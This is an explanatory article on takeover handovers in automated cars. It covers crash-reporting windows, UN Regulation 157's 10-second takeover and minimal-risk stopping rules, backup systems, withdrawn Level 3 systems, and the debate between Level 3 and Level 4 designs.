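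In the 16 Tesla crashes, the handover in the last second is better understood as a sign that avoidance had already failed. A longer warning period would have made no difference in the Ford crashes, because the system did not detect the need for a warning until the last instant. Such a car must either detect stationary objects much better or keep the driver attentive throughout. Preventing the accidental overrides, which were unrelated to detection, depends on how the car responds when someone moves the wheel and on whether the driver can tell which functions are still working.

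Signs of attention were unreliable in several of these crashes. All 11 Tesla drivers for whom NHTSA had detailed data had their hands on the wheel, and nine received no alert about their attention until the last minute before the crash. The Philadelphia driver's eyes were directed at the road. A system that checked only hands or only gaze could have judged these drivers ready to take over.

### Which crashes count as automated?

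If a crash counts as automated only when the system is on at impact, a handover half a second earlier makes it count as manual. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of a rule that dates from 2021, avoids this miscounting by requiring manufacturers to report certain crashes if the automation was on at impact or at any time in the previous 30 seconds. For Level 2 cars, the crash must also have involved a death, a hospital visit, an inflated airbag, a towed vehicle, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.

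The table applies three possible windows to crashes like those above and to two invented ones.

| Crash | On at impact | 5-second window | 30-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford hits a stationary car with BlueCruise on | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Autopilot gives up control 0.8 s before impact | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
| SU7 driver takes over 1 to 3 s before impact | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
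| Driver takes over, weaves and hits a barrier 20 s later | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Driver leaves a convoy, follows too closely and crashes 3 minutes later | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The last row matters for platoons because drivers in the German simulator experiment kept shorter gaps for about six minutes after leaving an automated convoy. A 30-second window would therefore miss most crashes caused by those shorter gaps.

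A longer window would include more of these crashes, but also more that have nothing to do with automation. For example, a driver might switch the system off before an exit and be hit by a speeding lorry 25 seconds later. A crash within the window is therefore only a candidate for investigation. NHTSA set aside 377 of its 956 Tesla crashes because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or not relevant.

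The window also works only if the manufacturer learns about the crash. Ford found out about the San Antonio collision two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia one after a month, when the NTSB called. Its cars sent driving data to the company, but not whether an airbag had inflated.

Tesla filed 2,439 crash reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, while Ford filed 35. The difference is partly because Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of many crashes. Even Tesla's data are incomplete, because it mostly receives these notifications when an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that American police record.

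Comparing manufacturers by their number of reports is therefore misleading. A fair comparison would also need the distance driven with each system switched on. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to report that distance. The NTSB closed the recommendation in 2026, classing NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

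## How do rules and vehicle designs try to prevent sudden handovers?

The car is usually designed to keep driving while the driver gets ready to take over, and to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 motorway driving, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds to take over. BMW and Mercedes-Benz have removed their Level 3 systems from their updated flagship cars, mainly because of high costs and weak demand. People still disagree about whether a car should hand over control at motorway speed at all.

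### A takeover under UN Regulation 157

The current rules, in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), apply on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version limited automated driving to 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four later supplements on matters such as data recording and lane changes, which do not change the handover times.

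Suppose a Level 3 car is driving at 130 km/h while its driver watches a film on the central screen, and the automation detects missing lane markings ahead. The system must immediately issue a takeover request, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. The film stops, and the car keeps steering and controlling its speed, though it may slow down. Within 4 seconds the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.

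If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally at least 10 seconds after the takeover request began. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take control during the stop. The table gives the distance the car covers if it holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

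| Speed | During the 10 seconds | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 165 m | 35 m | 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 265 m | 85 m | 350 m |
| 130 km/h | 360 m | 165 m | 525 m |

For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h that means at least 525 m ahead. For an unexpected event, the request must come as soon as the car detects the problem, and the problem may be much closer than 525 m.

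If the problem is a blocked lane 200 m ahead, the car would reach it in 5.5 seconds, before the driver's 10 seconds are up. The regulation therefore requires the car itself to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blockage at any speed at which it operates. In this example, steady braking at 3.3 m/s² is enough. The driver takes over to continue the journey after the automation reaches its limit, but the car must avoid the obstacle whether or not the driver responds.

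The takeover experiments suggest that ten seconds is enough for most distracted drivers to resume control, but some haven't checked their mirrors by then, and the slowest take more than twice as long to take over. The automatic stop protects against drivers who respond too slowly, but not against a driver who takes over in six seconds and changes lane without looking.

### Making sure that someone is driving

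Regulation 157 is also meant to prevent accidental handovers. A driver can switch the system off only with a deliberate action, such as a double press, and the car must check that the driver has control of the steering. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel slows the car and can trigger a takeover request, but the automation keeps steering. Turning the wheel hard enough overrides the system and ends automated driving, so the required force and duration must be high enough that an accidental nudge doesn't override it.

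When automated driving ends, the car must not switch itself to cruise control or continuous lane-keeping. It may reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency braking must stay on. Before dozens of Tesla crashes, automatic steering had stopped but cruise control was still holding the car's speed. These rules would prevent that combination.

In a December 2025 paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, Germany and the UK proposed a different approach, which would let newer automated systems fall back to driver assistance. The driver would have some help during the handover, but might believe the car was still doing all the driving. A clear signal and a check on the driver's attention would reduce that risk without removing it.

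The car must monitor the driver throughout. It issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is considered unavailable, the car gives a warning, then issues a takeover request if the driver doesn't react within 15 seconds.

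If a driver fell asleep just after last showing signs of being awake, the car might take 30 seconds to detect it, warn for 15 seconds and wait another 10 before starting to stop. At 130 km/h it would cover about 2 km in those 55 seconds. This delay is acceptable if the automation works the whole time, but it means the car can't rely on a driver being available at any particular moment.

The check is stricter when a driver grabs the wheel in response to a request, because the car must then confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that their eyes are mainly on the road or the mirrors. The BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia shows how such a check can fail. A camera recorded the driver as watching the road when she was apparently holding a phone in front of it.

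### When the automation itself fails

The 10-second rule is weakest in a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The car may then start its minimal risk manoeuvre immediately and brake harder than 4 m/s². The regulation allows for a car in this condition no longer meeting all the requirements, and obliges it only to "aim at enabling a safe transition" to the driver. Manufacturers must declare which failures trigger an immediate stop, and an independent technical service assesses how the car behaves.

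The regulation therefore doesn't guarantee every driver 10 seconds of working automation. Once the main system has failed, a car's backup systems matter more than the warning, because how long the automation keeps working depends on them.

### The following distance is far longer than a platoon's

Regulation 157 sets a minimum following distance for speeds up to 60 km/h, and this distance increases with speed. The last column gives a 6 m platoon gap in seconds for comparison.

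| Speed | Car | Truck or bus | A 6 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6.7 m (1.2 s) | 8.9 m (1.6 s) | 1.1 s |
| 40 km/h | 15.6 m (1.4 s) | 22.2 m (2.0 s) | 0.5 s |
| 60 km/h | 26.7 m (1.6 s) | 40.0 m (2.4 s) | 0.4 s |

Above 60 km/h, the car must keep the distance required by the country it is in. French law, for example, requires a gap of at least two seconds, which at 108 km/h is 60 m, ten times the platoon gap. A tightly coupled platoon would break the rules at any speed above about 20 km/h. A national exception could allow it above 60 km/h, but below that speed the distances in the table would still apply.

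These distances are also much longer than an automated car needs to avoid a collision. By the stopping-distance formula, a following car with a 0.15-second delay and brakes a quarter weaker than the leader's would need about 8 m at 60 km/h, less than a third of the required 26.7 m. The extra distance leaves room for worse brakes and for a driver who has just taken over. With a gap of 1.6 seconds, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to start braking could just avoid a collision if both cars had equally strong brakes.

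The rules also cover vehicles that cut in. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the automated car must avoid a collision as long as the gap is more than about 12 m when that vehicle enters the lane and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The automated car must then restore its normal distance without harsh braking, so that it doesn't disturb the traffic behind.

### Level 3 cars on sale

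In 2026 the two best-known Level 3 systems disappeared from the cars that had introduced them.

| Maker | Top speed under Level 3 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 95 km/h in Germany, 64 km/h in the US | Left out of the updated S-Class and EQS in 2026 |
| BMW | 60 km/h | Dropped from the updated 7 Series in 2026 |
| Stellantis | 60 km/h | Shelved in 2025 |
| Changan and Arcfox | 50 km/h and 80 km/h | Licensed for trials in China in December 2025 |
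| General Motors | Motorway use planned | Announced for 2028 |

Mercedes started selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022. The American version worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). American customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Mercedes ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the laser sensors. Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, has since conceded that the system came too early to be useful to most customers.

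BMW charged €6,000 for its system, which drove only in slow motorway traffic. TechRider.ro's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă* reports that its replacement is a Level 2 system expected to cost €1,450. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h but have to keep watching the road. A BMW spokesperson blamed the change on the cost of equipment, validation and regulatory monitoring, according to HDmotori's *Passo indietro Mercedes e BMW sulla guida autonoma*. BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that demand was too low for the system to be profitable.

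The law also made Level 3 less attractive to manufacturers. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) notes that the manufacturer is liable when a Level 3 system is driving, while the driver remains responsible at Level 2. Few countries have adopted the 130 km/h rules into national law, so the European market has been mostly limited to Germany.

These reasons show that customers wouldn't pay much for a system limited to traffic jams, but they aren't crash data and give little evidence about whether handovers are safe. Low speed also helped make the systems easier to defend. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs only 200 m to warn its driver for 10 seconds and stop, and stopping in a traffic jam is much less dangerous than stopping in fast traffic. Customers mostly wanted automation at higher speeds, where it is harder both to warn the driver in time and to stop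 safely.

Accounts of Mercedes's plans differ. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company will concentrate on Level 4 and expects to sell it after 2030. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h, without a firm date. Mercedes's head of driver assistance said in June that it was not giving up on Level 3.

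### Level 4 and the problem of where to stop

A Level 4 car must reach a safe state without help from anyone inside. It can still let a person drive, for example after leaving the motorway, but it can't depend on that person to respond. If heavy rain blinds a sensor, the car might slow down, take the next exit and park. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) introduced EU approval rules for such vehicles.

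This removes the forced handover, but the car still has to choose where to stop, which is difficult. A car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle, and even an alert driver approaching at 130 km/h needs about 136 m to stop, or more on a wet road. Both BlueCruise crashes involved cars standing still on a fast road at night.

Leaving the motorway is usually best if the car can still drive safely. The next best option is to stop on a wide hard shoulder or in a refuge area. Stopping in a running lane should be the last resort, though it may be right if the car has lost its steering or can't detect traffic beside it.

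Even reaching the shoulder involves some risk. Regulation 157 allows a car making a minimal risk manoeuvre to force an approaching vehicle to brake at up to 3.7 m/s², compared with 3 m/s² for an ordinary lane change. If the car is moving towards a slower lane or the shoulder, it must indicate first but may leave a gap of only half a second to the vehicle behind, which is 10 m at 72 km/h. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop partly on the lane marking.

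The new UN rules for automated driving call the result of such a stop a "mitigated risk condition". In a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering society SAE points out that the draft rules didn't define an unsafe stopping place. A manufacturer would have to report a car that failed to stop when it should, but not one that stopped in a dangerous place. Without those reports, regulators could count a stop just beyond a blind bend as a success.

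A safe stop also depends on the car detecting that it needs to stop. Waymo's Level 4 cars drove into closed motorway lanes partly because their software failed to detect the closures.

### What the backup systems must do

In an ordinary car, the driver is a mechanical backup if the power assistance fails, because a strong push on the pedal still works the brakes and the steering wheel still turns the front tyres. A person reading with their feet away from the pedals can't do this in time, so an automated car needs a second system that can brake and steer without the driver.

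A car travelling at 130 km/h that gives 10 seconds of warning and then brakes at 4 m/s² takes about 19 seconds to stop, or 28 seconds if it brakes at 2 m/s². After one failure, the remaining brakes, steering, computer and sensors therefore need to work for roughly 20 to 30 seconds, and longer if the car has to reach an exit. The backup power supply must last as long and keep the hazard lights on afterwards.

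The switch from the main system to the backup must also be much faster than a handover to a person. In a platoon with 5 m gaps, if the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the car behind has about 0.65 seconds to start braking hard. A backup computer that took a second to start would be too late, so the backup has to run continuously and track the car's position and speed.

Backup systems don't always need to be as strong as the main ones. A second brake that could slow a car at only 4 m/s² would still bring a single car to a normal controlled stop. In a platoon, however, a follower with only this brake would need a gap of about 61 m at 108 km/h to avoid hitting a leader that braked at 8 m/s². The whole group would have to slow gently and let the damaged car drop back before anything else went wrong.

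The backup helps only if it works when the car needs it. Suppose a backup brake fails without warning once in 100,000 hours of driving, and the car drives 400 hours a year. The chance that the brake is already broken at a random moment is about 0.2% if only a yearly inspection would find the fault, but about 0.0005% if the car tests the brake every hour. Regulation 157 therefore requires continuous self-checks and bars a car from starting automated driving if it has a fault that affects safe operation.

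The two systems should also share as little as possible, so that one fault can't disable both. But separate wiring, sensors and software add to the cost that made Level 3 hard to sell.

### The new UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted two matching sets of rules that cover automated driving in general, well beyond the motorway systems in Regulation 157. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor them after sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Vehicles must also record safety data.

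The central requirement is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) says the rules rely more on this evidence and on monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

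This approach suits systems that differ widely, and a manufacturer can't satisfy it by tuning a car to pass a few known tests. But it relies more on reviewers' judgement than a fixed 10-second minimum does, which makes it harder to check. One reviewer might accept 6 seconds as "enough time for a safe handover" while another might require 15.

One set of rules, UN Regulation 185, will become law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the relevant agreement object within six months of a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. Under that agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The other set belongs to a separate agreement that includes the US, and each country decides how much of that set to adopt.

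Several governments already want stricter handover rules. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council put forward a package of amendments in October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. They would require the car to:

- reduce its control gradually, and take it back if the driver isn't controlling the car safely
- cancel the handover if the driver isn't properly engaged when the time runs out, and make a safe stop if the car itself had started the handover
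- make a safe stop without attempting a handover if there isn't enough time for one

The last change would rule out the typical late handover, in which the car gives up control moments before a crash. Stopping would then become the difficult part, and the UK has listed open questions about how to assess the risk of stopping and what the car should do afterwards. The European Commission has separately proposed that manufacturers prepare a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

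### China and the United States

China tightened its rules after the Xiaomi SU7 crash. In April 2025 its industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their assistance systems could do and to test software properly before sending it to customers' cars. In September it published draft compulsory safety rules for Level 2 systems, including rules on driver monitoring.

In December 2025 the ministry licensed two Level 3 models for trials on named roads in Chongqing and Beijing. S&P Global reports that China still prohibits hands-free driving at Level 2 and Level 3. Keeping hands on the wheel saves a second or two in a takeover, but it doesn't make a driver watch the road. China is also writing a national regulation for automated driving, which builds on the UN draft with more detailed provisions, according to the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

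The US has no national equivalent of the 10-second rule. Manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall if it finds a defect. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on how the UN rules might fit with American standards. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on roadworks, remote assistance and how cars communicate with drivers. The comment period runs until July 2027, so binding rules on handovers are unlikely soon.

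Each state decides how closely vehicles may follow one another. Most forbid drivers to follow more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", which leaves it unclear whether a platoon is legal. A court might accept a 6 m gap because automated brakes respond quickly, or reject it because no careful driver would follow that closely. Some states set a minimum distance for trucks. California requires many heavy trucks to stay at least 300 feet (91 m) behind one another outside towns.

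Other states have made exceptions. Since 2017, Texas has allowed drivers to use a system that electronically coordinates the braking of two vehicles to help them keep a safe distance. Because state laws differ, a platoon may have to widen its gaps or break up at a state border. These laws also generally permit platoons without setting a minimum gap or a procedure for returning control to the driver, so they don't solve the safety problem.

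### Should a car hand over control at high speed?

Most carmakers have chosen Level 2, which relies on the driver to notice hazards that the automation has missed and may give no warning. Many of the Tesla drivers in NHTSA's review hit hazards that had been visible for several seconds. A Level 3 car must deal with the hazard itself and keep driving while the person gets ready to take over. This makes a strong case for Level 3 over Level 2, provided that the car meets the rules.

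Opponents answer that a Level 3 car needs almost everything a Level 4 car needs, because it must detect obstacles, survive a failure and stop safely when nobody responds. They see little reason to involve a drowsy or distracted person if the car can do all that, and think the person will often be too late if it can't. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* quotes an expert who said that for Level 3 the "juice isn't worth the squeeze". The experiments partly support this view, because a few drivers respond very slowly and others steer badly just after taking over.

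But Level 4 requires more than the ability to stop safely. A Level 3 car can ask its driver to deal with confusing roadworks, while a Level 4 car must either get through them itself or stop. If the driver responds in time, the Level 3 car also avoids stopping in fast traffic.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Level 3 cars meet a situation their automation can't handle a million times a year. If 99% of drivers take over in time, the cars make 10,000 emergency stops. If Level 4 cars could resolve 95% of the same situations by themselves, they would make 50,000 stops. If one stop in 1,000 led to a crash, Level 3 would have 10 such crashes and Level 4 would have 50. Level 3 would lose that advantage if more than about one takeover in 25,000 caused a crash. The dispute depends on the real values of these rates, but experiments with a few dozen drivers can't measure a risk as small as one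 in 25,000.

The risks of a handover and of a stop depend on speed and following distance. At 60 km/h in a traffic jam, the driver has time to take over, and stopping is fairly safe. Both are riskier at 130 km/h, but the fastest system Mercedes sold worked only up to 95 km/h, so its customers' experience can't show how safe either is at that higher speed. In a platoon with 5 m gaps, a person can't respond quickly enough to an emergency, so the car must handle it alone.

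A planned handover at high speed therefore seems acceptable if the car has a normal following distance, keeps control until the driver is ready and can stop safely if the driver never is. It seems unacceptable for a car to need a handover to avoid a crash. Under such a rule, the choice between Level 3 and Level 4 would depend mostly on how often a car may request a handover and how safely it can stop if the driver doesn't take over.
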